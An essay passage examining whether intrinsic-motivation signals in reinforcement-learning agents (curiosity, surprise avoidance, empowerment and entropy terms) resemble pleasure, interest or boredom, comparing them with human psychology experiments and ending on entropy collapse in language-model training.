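Learning progress measures how fast the agent is improving, but it doesn't specify what the agent wants to know or what would count as an answer. An agent could make steady progress at predicting the colours of doors without representing the colour of the next door as something it doesn't know. Butlin's first condition for a valenced experience is that it picks out something that is happening or that the agent imagines, and a rate of improvement doesn't do this. The rate could at most measure how strong an interest is, and the agent would need some other internal state to determine what the interest is in.

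## Does a curious agent's signal behave like enjoyment?

Something can attract or interest people without pleasing them. A driver who slows down to look at a car crash feels drawn to it, and perhaps interested, without enjoying it. An intrinsic bonus attracts an agent, because training makes the agent more likely to go where it has received the bonus. Learning progress also has a good deal in common with interest. But only enjoyment is pleasant by definition, so attracting an agent or resembling interest isn't enough to make a bonus a form of pleasure.

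### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", a motivational pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. People with a drug addiction may want the drug intensely but get little pleasure from it. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020), in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, apply this distinction to knowledge. They think uncertainty motivates people in two ways. People judge from experience that an answer will be worth having, and they also feel an urge to have it now. Liking can come only later, when they learn the answer.

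We can't tell from its timing whether a curiosity bonus resembles liking or a signal that serves only for learning. The bonus arrives with the new observation, and either one would occur at that moment.

Impatience helps to identify the urge in people. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more willing to hear something unpleasant about themselves if they could hear it immediately. A discount factor gives an artificial agent a similar preference for bonuses that come sooner. Another sign of the urge is that it depends on the state of the body, as hunger makes food more tempting. The weight on a bonus doesn't vary like this unless a designer makes it do so, though FitzGibbon and colleagues admit that they don't know which bodily state would have this effect on human curiosity.

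People can also find something interesting without liking it. In *Must Interesting Things Be Pleasant?*, Turner and Silvia (2006) tested whether people find things interesting mainly because they find them pleasant, as some psychologists had proposed. They showed people calming and disturbing paintings, and people found the disturbing ones interesting but unpleasant to look at. How pleasant a painting seemed predicted how much people enjoyed it, but not how interesting they found it. So even a bonus that matched human interest perfectly might not correspond to anything pleasant.

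### Curiosity that pulls without pleasing

The Association for Psychological Science, in *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, describes a 2016 study in which Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan let 54 students play with ten trick pens while waiting for what the students thought was the real experiment. Some of the pens gave an electric shock, of about 60 volts according to Chicago Booth Review in *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016). Students who knew which five pens gave shocks clicked about two shock pens and one harmless pen. Students who knew only that some of the ten gave shocks clicked about five.

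In another of Hsee and Ruan's experiments, people could press 48 buttons, each of which played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. Those who mostly couldn't tell which sound was coming pressed about 39 buttons, compared with about 28 for those who mostly could. The first group also felt worse afterwards. This shows that curiosity can keep people doing something that makes them less happy. It doesn't show that finding out was itself unpleasant, because people who press more buttons usually hear more fingernails.

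People will also risk pain for an answer they don't need. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, showed people videos of magic tricks and pictures of food. After each one, a wheel of fortune showed the odds of a gamble, with the chance of losing ranging from about 17% to 83%. If they gambled and won, they might learn how the trick worked, or eat the food, after the experiment, but if they lost, they should expect a shock.

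In the first experiment, with 32 people, each one-unit rise in curiosity or appetite on the model's scale roughly doubled the odds of accepting the gamble, whatever the risk. To check whether curiosity simply made people too optimistic, Lau and colleagues asked 29 others to estimate their chances of winning before deciding. Curious people accepted more gambles but didn't think they were more likely to win. In a third group of 61 people in a brain scanner, the striatum was more active when people accepted a gamble than when they rejected one, both for food and for answers.

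All of this is evidence about wanting. Lau and colleagues measured how curious people were and what they would risk, not how much they enjoyed learning the secret. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe a game in which people wanted information that made them feel worse. Players inflated a virtual balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. After stopping, they would spend effort, time and even money to find out how much further they could have gone. The information was useless for later rounds and usually gave them reason to regret stopping when they did.

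The psychologist Amitai Shenhav would resist this separation of motivation from feeling. Hadi (2026) reports in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* that Shenhav thinks people always act to reach what they expect will feel better or avoid what they expect will feel worse. Someone who clicks a suspicious pen, for example, might expect relief from uncertainty. Shenhav also thinks that people predict fairly well how an outcome will feel, and that their mistakes are mainly about which outcome they will get.

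One of Hsee and Ruan's results makes it harder to believe that expected feelings guide curious choices. They hid unpleasant pictures of insects and let people click to reveal them. People who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice revealed fewer pictures and were happier. If expected feelings had already been guiding them, asking for a prediction should have made little difference. Shenhav could answer that the question brought different outcomes to mind, but then the feelings that guide a choice may be only a small part of what the person could have foreseen.

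Experimenters can ask people how they feel, but with an artificial agent they must rely mostly on its choices. An agent that gives up treasure for a curiosity bonus provides the same kind of evidence as a person who risks an electric shock to learn how a magic trick works.

### The discomfort of not knowing

Berlyne thought that curiosity is unpleasant and that satisfying it is rewarding. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the induction and relief of perceptual curiosity* (2012), Jepma, Verdonschot and colleagues looked for signs of this in the brain. They showed 19 people blurred pictures of common objects, each followed by either the clear version or a clear picture of something else. Blurred pictures produced more activity than clear ones in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which respond to pain, conflict and uncertainty. When the clear version appeared, the striatum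 became more active. In a surprise test, people remembered about ten of the pictures that had resolved a blur and six of those that hadn't.

This pattern fits Berlyne's theory, but nobody in the experiment rated how pleasant the pictures were, and the same brain regions have other functions. In *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, people who chose to see images of death and violence had more activity in the striatum, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared. The paper warns against concluding that the choice was "rewarding". If the striatum can be active without pleasure, the insula can presumably be active without discomfort.

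Ratings are more mixed. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020), in *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious*, review experiments in which they made people curious about a video. In one, some participants expected to see it in a minute and others in half an hour. The two groups were about equally curious, but the group with the longer wait felt less positive and more annoyed at not knowing (3.68 against 2.61 on average). Even their annoyance was below the middle of the scale, and it eased as the half hour ran out.

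Noordewier and van Dijk conclude that curiosity is more unpleasant when people lack one specific piece of information, are close to getting it and have to wait for it. They predict that people will enjoy wandering around an unfamiliar city more than waiting to find out what is in a particular box. If they are right, the exploration that novelty bonuses produce resembles the more enjoyable kind of curiosity.

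People may also like part of the wait. Hsiung and colleagues (2023) found that curiosity could feel good or bad depending on how far someone had got in gathering information. When participants could choose to see a spoiler, the more curious ones tended to keep watching instead.

Nothing in a simple curious agent resembles this changing mixture of impatience and anticipation. Suppose the adventurer is about to enter a library and expects a bonus of 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.9. The door turns out to be locked, and the way round takes ten more moves. The estimated value of the new position is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039, so

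δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.039 − 0.1 = −0.065

On the prediction-error account, the agent has one small disappointment at the door. During the detour its estimates rise exactly as expected, so δ is zero at every move, including the one that gets it in. On the reward account, the whole detour is neutral. The agent gets neither the annoyance people report during a long wait nor the excitement they report near the end of it.

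### Does learning make people happy?

Some findings suggest that learning itself affects how people feel. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood follows how recent rewards compare with expectations. But in most experiments, a better-than-expected reward also teaches people something, so it is unclear whether the reward or the learning improves their mood.

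Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated learning from reward in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. They asked 75 people to bet on races between two cars. One car won 80% of the time, and players had to work out which. Before every race, players saw the prize for each car. The prizes changed at random, so their size didn't help predict future races. Players rated how happy they were every three or four races.

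Suppose a player thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. If the prize is 50 points, the player expected 40 on average, so the reward prediction error is 10. If the prize is 10 points, the error is only 2. But the error about the chance of winning is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in both cases, and only this error helps the player bet better next time.

Happiness followed the error about the chance of winning more closely than it followed the reward prediction error. A model based on the first error fit better by 399 points on a standard measure, and by 240 points in a second version where the better car changed every 20 races. Players cared about prizes when they chose a car, but the size of a prize had little effect on how they felt after winning it.

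Players' mood depended on the sign of the prediction error, which a curiosity bonus based on squared error ignores, so the result supports such bonuses less than the paper's title suggests. If a car with an 80% chance of winning loses, the error is −0.8. If a car with a 20% chance wins, it is +0.8. The bonus would be 0.64 in both cases. The unexpected loss may be informative, but it lowered the players' mood, while the unexpected win raised it. In the first version, average happiness was about 64 after a win and 35 after a loss.

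Players were not happier when they had more to learn, either. When the better car kept changing, they adjusted their beliefs about three times as much after each race, yet their average happiness was 49.5, compared with 55.0 when the better car stayed the same. This was perhaps partly because they chose worse and won less. A simpler model that counted only recent wins and losses, without expectations, also predicted happiness about as well as Blain and Rutledge's preferred model, slightly worse in the stable version and slightly better in the changing one. So the experiment is good evidence that the size of a reward can matter little to mood, but weaker evidence that mood depends on learning instead.

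Blain and Rutledge suggest that reducing uncertainty might be a reward in its own right, and that mood ratings could show how much it is worth compared with money. An experiment testing this would bear much more directly on curiosity bonuses.

Evidence also links variety to good moods. Heller, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Association between Real-World Experiential Diversity and Positive Affect Relates to Hippocampal–Striatal Functional Connectivity*, tracked the phones of 132 people in New York and Miami for three to four months and asked them by text message how they felt. They measured variety by the entropy of a person's location. Staying at home all day scores 0 bits, and dividing the day equally between four places scores 2. People felt more positive on days when their movements were more varied.

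This is the human evidence that comes closest to supporting a novelty bonus as a form of enjoyment, because it concerns both variety and pleasant feeling. But people may go out more because they are already in a good mood. A varied day also often includes friends, exercise or a good lunch, none of which are part of the agent's bonus for entering a new room.

### Is a prediction error good or bad?

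Some theories of emotion imply that a bonus for prediction error has the wrong sign for pleasure. They belong to predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. On these theories, errors are in themselves something to reduce, and pleasure comes from reducing them.

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, give the idea a formula:

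valence = −dF/dt

F is free energy, which in simple cases we can think of as the size of the prediction error. Valence is positive while F is falling and negative while it is rising. *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017) likewise ties feeling to the rate at which errors shrink or grow. *The Feeling of Grip* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2019) adds an expectation, so that people feel good when they reduce error faster than they expected to and bad when they reduce it more slowly.

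The lamp that is always on shows how these differ. The predictor's squared error for it was 0.25 at the first look, 0.0625 at the second and 0.0156 at the third. Both changes are pleasant by Joffily and Coricelli's formula because the error fell each time, first by about 0.19 and then by about 0.05. If the observer expected a fall of 0.1 each time, Kiverstein and colleagues' version makes the first change pleasant and the second slightly unpleasant, because the second fall was smaller than expected.

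An error bonus and a theory of error reduction can give opposite results for the same event. Suppose a lamp that has been on for a very long time goes out. The predictor gave a probability of almost 1 that it would stay on, so the squared error jumps from about 0 to about 1.

| Event | Error bonus | Learning progress | Change in error since last look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at a new lamp | 0.06 | 0.05 | Falls by 0.19 |
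| Another flip of a fair coin | 0.25 | 0 | None |
| A familiar lamp goes out | 1 | 0.75 | Rises by 1 |

The error bonus is largest when a familiar lamp fails, the only event that is unpleasant under Joffily and Coricelli's formula. Learning progress seems closest in spirit to these theories, but it is also high here, because an update on the dark lamp helps the predictor a lot. In the theories, pleasantness depends on how one moment compares with the next, and things got worse when the lamp failed. Hou and colleagues' bonus for noisy environments comes closer to the theories, since it should be negative when a familiar lamp fails.

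Kiverstein and colleagues argue that people look for puzzles, even if being wrong is unpleasant, because they look for errors they can reduce. A crossword gives the solver many small uncertainties and a good chance of resolving each one. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives a related account, in which information gain rises with surprise and then falls. Boredom occurs where surprise is low, and confusion where it is high. An error bonus has no such peak, because it keeps growing as surprise grows.

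Experiments on people also suggest that resolving uncertainty is the rewarding part. Shen, Hsee and Talloen (2018) found that uncertain rewards could make people more willing to repeat an activity, but only if they learned at once what they had won. *Visual affects* used Mooney images, which look like meaningless black and white patches until the viewer sees the object in them. The 279 participants guessed the object and rated how curious they were, then rated how strong their "aha" experience was when they saw the solution. Both ratings were related to how much information the solution provided.

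The theories and the error bonus conflict only if the bonus is supposed to measure pleasure. A lamp that goes out unexpectedly can be unpleasant and still make someone want to find out why. An error bonus could then be a fair model of what attracts people's attention, and the later fall in error a model of what they enjoy. But in that case the bonus itself would not represent pleasure. An agent rewarded only for error gets less reward as it comes to understand the lamp, which is when, according to the theories, it should feel good.

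### Agents that avoid surprise

Designers can also reward an agent for avoiding surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with the reward

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that a model, fitted to the states the agent has seen so far, gives to the present state. With logarithms to base 2, a state with a probability of 0.5 earns −1 and a state with a probability of 0.01 earns −6.64. The agent therefore does best by keeping its surroundings familiar.

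In a quiet environment, such an agent could stay still. Berseth and colleagues put theirs in environments that become disordered unless the agent intervenes. In Tetris, blocks keep falling, and a growing pile creates arrangements the agent hasn't seen. The agent learned to clear rows without receiving any points for it. In a scenario from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs.

Curious agents also learned to survive in many games, but they did so because dying took them back to a screen they knew well. Two agents can therefore stay alive in the same game even though one was rewarded for surprise and the other was penalized for it. An observer might say the first enjoys the excitement and the second is anxious to keep things under control, though their training differs mainly in the sign of one term.

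On the reward account, the agent that avoids surprise can never feel pleasure, because its reward is never above zero when p(s) is an ordinary probability, and the curious agent can never feel displeasure, because its reward is never below zero. It is hard to believe that the surprise-avoiding Tetris player suffers through every game, including those it plays perfectly, just because its designers defined its reward with a logarithm.

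Another reading, which seems better, is that surprise is good for one agent and bad for the other, as it is for different people. Noordewier and van Dijk note that odd pictures, such as an Inuit in a desert, appeal more to people who are open to new experiences than to people with a strong need for structure. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* models such differences with a single weight on information. With a strongly negative weight, the simulated agent keeps repeating whichever of two options it happened to choose first. On this reading, a designer can't use theories of how surprise feels to people to find out whether it is pleasant for an agent, because training may have given the agent the opposite attitude.

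### Does a fading bonus feel like boredom?

When an agent has explored a room thoroughly, its curiosity bonus there approaches zero and it goes elsewhere, which looks like boredom. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, build an agent around this comparison and describe it as a game between a thrower and a catcher. The catcher learns to anticipate where the ball will go, and the thrower is rewarded when the catcher improves. Once the catcher has learned a throw, the thrower gets no more reward for it and has to invent another.

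The agent built by Yu and colleagues has a policy with a model that predicts what each action will do. A second model predicts what will happen next without knowing which action the agent will take. Yu and colleagues use "boredom" to mean the second model catching up with the first, and they reward the agent for how much the second model has just caught up. Agents with this mechanism learned better models of their environment than other curious agents did.

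Yu and colleagues cite evidence that human boredom feels bad, beyond the loss of interest, and that it can raise heart rate and other signs of arousal. Their agent's reward for a familiar outcome shrinks towards zero, which is not a bad feeling on any of the accounts. Any small disappointments while the bonus fades soon stop, whereas a bored person usually feels worse as the hours pass.

The difference is clearest when there is no way out. A person stuck in an empty waiting room without a phone is more bored than one who could leave at any time. A curious agent locked in a familiar room receives a bonus of nearly zero, correctly expects nearly zero and has no better room to go to. Its state is neutral on both the reward and prediction-error accounts. An agent that can leave a dull room does so because it expects a larger bonus elsewhere, and the dull room need not be unpleasant for that to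 happen.

Boredom can also make painful things attractive. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes experiments in which people had nothing to do but think or give themselves electric shocks. Most tried all four types of shock on offer, and many said afterwards that they were curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in an experiment where they had tried each strength beforehand. This drop resembles a fading novelty bonus, since the shocks lost some of their appeal once people knew what they were like. But the resemblance is again in what attracted people, and it gives no reason to infer that they found the shocks pleasant.

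A designer who wanted something more like boredom could penalize familiarity instead of merely not rewarding it. One of Petrowski and Gašić's agents with a "chronic pain" signal illustrates the effect. Its computed well-being was below zero almost all the time and rose to about zero only when it reached food, which they compare to relief. The agent found food faster than one whose well-being was usually positive, so a signal that provides only relief can motivate an agent at least as well as one that provides pleasure.

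### The pleasure of control

Empowerment would have to resemble a different pleasure, that of being in control. People do seem to like being able to influence what happens.

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, tested this by scanning people's brains during a simple game. Before each round, a symbol showed players whether they would choose between two keys or have to press the one the computer picked. Players then won points or nothing. Choosing gave them no advantage, but they liked the free-choice symbol more than the forced-choice one, and it produced more activity in the ventral striatum.

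Unlike most of the evidence on curiosity, this includes a report of liking. But it fits empowerment less well than it first appears. If points come up at random whichever key a player presses, the player has zero empowerment over the points, and an agent whose empowerment bonus depended on them would be indifferent between the two symbols. People seem to have enjoyed choosing, or feeling in control, even though they had no real control over anything that mattered in the game.

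Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game*, studied control that makes a real difference, using data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements, including fire and water, and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Some objects can't be combined any further, while others are ingredients for many more. Players looked for combinations that would work, and also preferred those likely to produce an object with many further uses.

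The preference disappeared in a version of the game where players couldn't recognize the objects, so people must have been using their knowledge of the world to guess which objects would be useful before making them. This guessing goes beyond the mathematical definition of empowerment, which assumes that somebody already knows what every action can lead to. It also resembles human curiosity in a way that most bonuses don't, because objects appeal to people before they have any experience of them.

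However, the game recorded what players chose, not how they felt. They may have enjoyed having more options, or wanted them only as a means to the next discovery. According to Shenhav's theory, people don't pursue empowerment as a separate goal alongside feeling, so players would have wanted the options only as a means unless the options themselves felt good.

Losing control is another test, since people often find helplessness distressing for as long as it lasts. The agent on the grid receives its empowerment in bits as a reward at every step, which is 2.32 in the open. With a discount factor of 0.9, its estimated value there is 2.32/(1 − 0.9), or about 23. If it steps onto a conveyor belt that it can never leave or influence, its reward and future value both fall to zero, and δ is about −23. On the prediction-error account, this is severe displeasure, but it lasts only one step. Once the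 agent's estimates have adjusted, it has no reward and no error on the belt, so on both accounts it feels neither pleasure nor displeasure while it remains helpless.

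## Is an entropy term a reward or a rule about how to choose?

Novelty and curiosity bonuses depend on what an agent encounters, but an entropy term depends on how it chooses. Suppose the adventurer faces two doors and opens the left one with a probability of 0.9. The entropy of its policy in that room is

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) = 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

The entropy would be ln 2, or 0.693, if both doors were equally likely, and 0 if the agent always opened the same one. (Training programs usually take natural logarithms, so these numbers are not in bits.)

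Designers want some randomness because an agent that finds a coin behind the left door may soon open only that door and never learn what is behind the right one. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the A3C algorithm, reports that an entropy term improved exploration by discouraging agents from settling too early on a fixed but inferior way of acting.

### Loss placement and reward placement

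A3C puts the entropy term in the loss. With α as the weight on entropy, each update is roughly

θ ← θ + η [δ ∇ ln π(a|s) + α ∇H(π)]

The first part is the ordinary policy-gradient update. The second part moves the action probabilities in the current state closer together, whatever action the agent took there. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later algorithm common in language-model training, can use entropy in the same way.

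Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, put the entropy term in the reward instead. Their agent maximizes the sum of r + αH(π) over all its steps, so its value estimates include the expected entropy of its later choices.

Suppose a hall leads to a corridor where only one command is possible and to a round room with four equally good exits. Neither contains treasure. The entropy of the agent's choices is 0 in the corridor and at most ln 4, or about 1.39, in the round room. If the entropy term is added to the reward, with a weight α of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, going to the round room is worth 0.9 × 0.139 = 0.125 more than going to the corridor. If the term is added only to the loss, the two are worth the same. The agent will vary its choices if it enters the round room, but it isn't trained to go there.

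In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) describe putting the entropy term in the loss as "naive" because it ignores how an action affects entropy at later steps. In their Atari tests, the "proper" version, which includes entropy in the return, did as well as the naive one or possibly better.

### A reward for doing the unlikely

For a single decision, the loss term behaves much like a reward. Differentiating the entropy gives

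∇H = −Σ ∇π(a|s) ln π(a|s) − Σ ∇π(a|s)

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since ∇π = π ∇ ln π, the rest is

∇H = −E[ln π(a|s) ∇ ln π(a|s)]

An ordinary reward r contributes E[r ∇ ln π(a|s)] to the policy gradient. So, on average, the entropy term changes the policy as if each action earned a reward of −α ln π(a|s).

In the room with two doors, the agent would get 0.105α for choosing the left door and 2.303α for the right one. The amount for the right door is larger only because the agent rarely opens that door. If the agent's habits reversed, the two amounts would swap, even though nothing behind the doors had changed. If the agent chose both doors equally often, it would get 0.693α for either one, and the term would no longer favor one door over the other.

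Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, warn against treating an entropy term in the loss as a one-step bonus. A bonus can depend on where an action leads, and so favour one action over another, whereas the loss term acts on all the action probabilities in a state. The derivation concerns only the average update. When the entropy term is in the loss, the program never gives the agent a bonus of 2.303α for opening the right door, and it makes that door more likely even when the agent has just opened the left one.

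A loss term therefore has no valence on the reward account. It does on the reinforcement account, but oddly, the same update can be good or bad depending on what the agent has just done. With α = 1, a step size of 0.1 and one adjustable preference per door, the entropy part of one update lowers the left door's probability from 90% to 89.6%. This is slightly bad if the agent has just opened the left door, because the update makes that action less likely, and slightly good if it has just opened the right door, because the same parameter changes make that action more likely.

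### When the treasure and the empty room are worth the same

Now put a treasure worth 1 behind the left door and nothing behind the right, with α = 0.5. The agent should maximize the average of r − α ln π(a|s). If this total were higher for one door, the agent could gain by opening that door more often, which would make it less surprising and shrink its bonus. The best policy is therefore the one at which the totals are equal:

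π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ exp(r(a′)/α)

Here exp(1/0.5) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the probabilities are 0.881 for the treasure and 0.119 for the empty room. With the entropy term included, the treasure brings 1 + 0.5 × 0.127 = 1.063, and the empty room brings 0 + 0.5 × 2.127 = 1.063.

The agent opens the treasure door seven times as often as the door to the empty room, but on the reward account it enjoys both outcomes equally. On the prediction-error account, it feels nothing in either case, because it gets exactly the 1.063 it expected.

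These readings depend on how the program calculates the entropy term. Instead of adding −α ln π for the chosen action, it can add the average, αH, which is 0.183 here whichever door the agent opens. The program then also needs the loss term to influence the current choice. Schulman and colleagues use the average in their method, though with KL divergence instead of entropy. All three versions below have the same best policy, and the numbers are for an agent that has already reached it.

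| Where entropy enters | Reward for treasure, empty room | Value expected | δ for treasure, empty room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss | 1, 0 | 0.881 | +0.119, −0.881 |
| The reward, as the average αH | 1.183, 0.183 | 1.063 | +0.119, −0.881 |
| The reward, as −α ln π of the chosen action | 1.063, 1.063 | 1.063 | 0, 0 |

On the prediction-error account, the first two agents suffer a sharp disappointment about one time in eight and the third never does. Yet all three behave alike, and their updates all average zero. If valence depends on the role a state plays, it is hard to see how choosing between these formulas could create or remove a disappointment.

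The reinforcement account does no better. In the third version, no update changes anything. In the first version, with the same step size as before, finding the treasure lowers the probability of the left door from 88.1% to 87.9%, because the entropy term outweighs the small positive δ. Finding the empty room lowers the probability of the right door from 11.9% to 10.6%. These changes balance out over many choices, but each one makes the agent less likely to repeat what it just did. On this account, an agent that has reached its best policy would therefore have only bad experiences.

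### Giving up task reward for entropy

Over several steps, the placement of the entropy term changes what the agent does, because an agent with entropy in its reward will give up task reward to get more entropy. Yu, Zhang and Xu show this with a chain of five squares. The agent loses 0.05 for each move until it reaches the last square, where the episode ends. At the start of training it acts at random, with an entropy of about 0.7. With α = 0.2, it gains 0.14 per move from entropy, for a net reward of about 0.09. Finishing would end these gains, so the agent stays on the chain. When they kept α fixed, an agent trained with soft actor-critic hardly ever finished, while one with entropy only in the loss learned to finish.

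The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged robot, which could earn 300 points for walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. Partway through training, the robot did the splits and stayed there. It made no progress, but it didn't fall, so the episode ran to its time limit and the robot kept collecting entropy rewards. It still hadn't fully recovered long after the entropy reward had become very small.

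An entropy term in the reward therefore affects learning in the same way as a novelty bonus or treasure. An entropy term in the loss doesn't, because it never makes one place more worth reaching than another. If either term is a candidate for valence, it is the one in the reward. On the reward account, adding this term changes the chain from mildly unpleasant to mildly pleasant.

Whether that experience is positive or negative can depend on the units the designer chooses. For continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, entropy is calculated from probability densities and can be negative. An action spread evenly over a range of 2 metres has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Measured in kilometres, the range is 0.002 and the entropy is −6.2. Yu, Zhang and Xu point out that a negative entropy reward can make an agent end its episodes too early. Entropy over a list of separate commands is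 never negative.

Designers can often leave entropy out of the reward. Yu, Zhang and Xu compared the placements on many different simulated robot and control tasks, and found that entropy in the loss alone usually worked at least as well as including it in the reward. Even when an obstacle appeared only after training, the reward version scored no higher (9.46, against 9.68 for the loss version). *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that some related algorithms for Atari games stay robust with entropy switched off in both places. So an agent can keep varying its actions even when neither its reward nor its loss encourages variety.

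### Does the term respond to anything the agent meets?

Someone might object that an entropy term scores the agent's policy rather than anything in its world. Pain is a response to injury, and enjoyment to things like food or company, but the 2.303α bonus for opening the right door is a response to how likely the agent was to open it. People don't usually enjoy an action, such as ordering tea, more when they were unlikely to choose it.

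This is convincing for a single decision. Over a longer period, though, the entropy an agent can collect depends heavily on where it is and what is happening to it. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had no task reward and instead maximized the entropy of their future actions and, in some experiments, of the outcomes too.

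One entropy-seeking agent lived in four rooms with a little food in a corner of each. It had nine possible moves, including staying still, and lost a unit of energy at every step. If its energy ran out, it could do nothing more. It roamed through all four rooms, while a comparison agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one food source, and an agent that moved at random starved before it got far. When the entropy-seeking agent ran low on energy, it chose its moves with little or no randomness and went to the food.

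An agent that maximizes randomness can act predictably when doing so keeps it alive to make more random moves later. With nine equally likely moves, each step brings ln 9, or about 2.2, in entropy. If the discount factor is 0.9, a long life of such steps is worth up to 2.2/(1 − 0.9) = 22. Suppose the agent has energy for two more steps and the food is two steps away. Going straight to the food brings no entropy during those steps but leads to a future worth 0.81 × 22 = 17.8. Wandering brings at most 2.2 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 4.2 before the agent starves.

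The other agents were even livelier. A simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. It led the cat clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. An agent balancing a pole swung it from side to side. A four-legged robot trained with soft actor-critic and a task reward of zero learned to walk, and sometimes jumped and spun.

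*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that such agents seem to have goals because they value entropy over the long term rather than maximizing it at each step. The entropy term must therefore be part of the reward. If it were only in the loss, an agent with no task reward would move at random. Researchers are still working out how far the idea goes. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares it with rival theories, partly on whether goal-directed action emerges without an encoded goal.

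The objection does not hold for these agents, because the entropy they can expect rises with food and falls when a cat approaches. They are weaker evidence of anything like enjoyment. Curious agents also learned to survive in Atari games, for reasons unrelated to wanting to live, and "dancing" is an observer's description of a swinging pole. In another experiment, an agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time when only the entropy of its own actions counted, and nearly all the time when the entropy of the outcomes, including the pet's movements, counted equally. The agent would presumably do the same for any object that moved unpredictably, so this need not be kindness, though it looks like it.

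The reward account also has strange implications for what the agent feels. It implies that hunger never feels bad, that the starving agent's direct run to the food feels neutral because it involves no randomness, and that the agent is happiest when it is well fed and wandering about.

Entropy at least gives these agents a non-arbitrary zero point, because a dead agent has only one option forever and so has zero entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that if a designer subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions, the best possible score becomes zero in every state, alive or dead. The agent then has no reason to stay alive and wanders at random until it starves, even though within a single room the subtraction only moves the zero point.

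An entropy reward also fits one finding about people better than empowerment does. Players in Leotti and Delgado's game liked choosing between two keys themselves, even though the choice didn't affect their points. An agent with an entropy reward would also prefer to choose, because it can earn up to 0.693α when it chooses and earns nothing when the computer picks the key. But a player who enjoys choosing and always presses the left key has an entropy of zero, so people can like choosing without liking randomness.

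### A price that adjusts itself

Choosing α is difficult because the right value depends on the size of the task reward. If the treasure in the earlier example were worth 2 instead of 1, with α still at 0.5, the agent would open the left door 98.2% of the time rather than 88.1%. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the program adjust α during training. The designer sets a target for the average entropy, and after each batch the program applies

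α ← α − λ (H − H_target)

where λ is a small step size. With a target of 0.5 and a λ of 0.1, an entropy of 0.325 raises α by 0.0175, and an entropy of 0.693 lowers it by about 0.019.

This rule comes from a problem in which the agent maximizes only task reward, subject to the constraint that its choices have at least a set level of entropy on average. In the solution, α determines how heavily breaking the constraint is penalized, and it falls to zero if the agent would be random enough anyway. This makes the entropy term look like a rule about how to choose, which an agent could follow without taking pleasure in randomness.

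However, the constraint describes the designers' purpose, not what the agent learns from. While α is above zero, the value estimates still include future entropy, and the robot that did the splits used an automatically adjusted α. An adjustable α resembles an appetite in one respect, because randomness becomes more valuable when the agent has too little of it, as food does to a hungry animal. But unlike hunger, α changes behaviour only through further training.

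### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a new set of probabilities. When designers train it with rewards for correct answers, the entropy of these probabilities often falls steeply. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to training on accuracy alone, which reduces exploration and can leave the model stuck with a mediocre way of solving problems. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), this "entropy collapse" also makes the model's answers less varied and gives it less to learn from in later training.

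*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding an entropy term with a fixed weight to the loss isn't enough to prevent collapse. *PAEC* (2026) explains that such a term can also push probability towards tokens that make no sense. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and gives the best one a probability of 99%. If the other 1% goes to a single sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056. If it is spread evenly over all the remaining tokens, the entropy is 0.171. The term therefore rewards the second distribution about three times as much, even though nearly all the extra tokens are useless. *PAEC* proposes supporting entropy only at the points in an answer where the choice of token matters.

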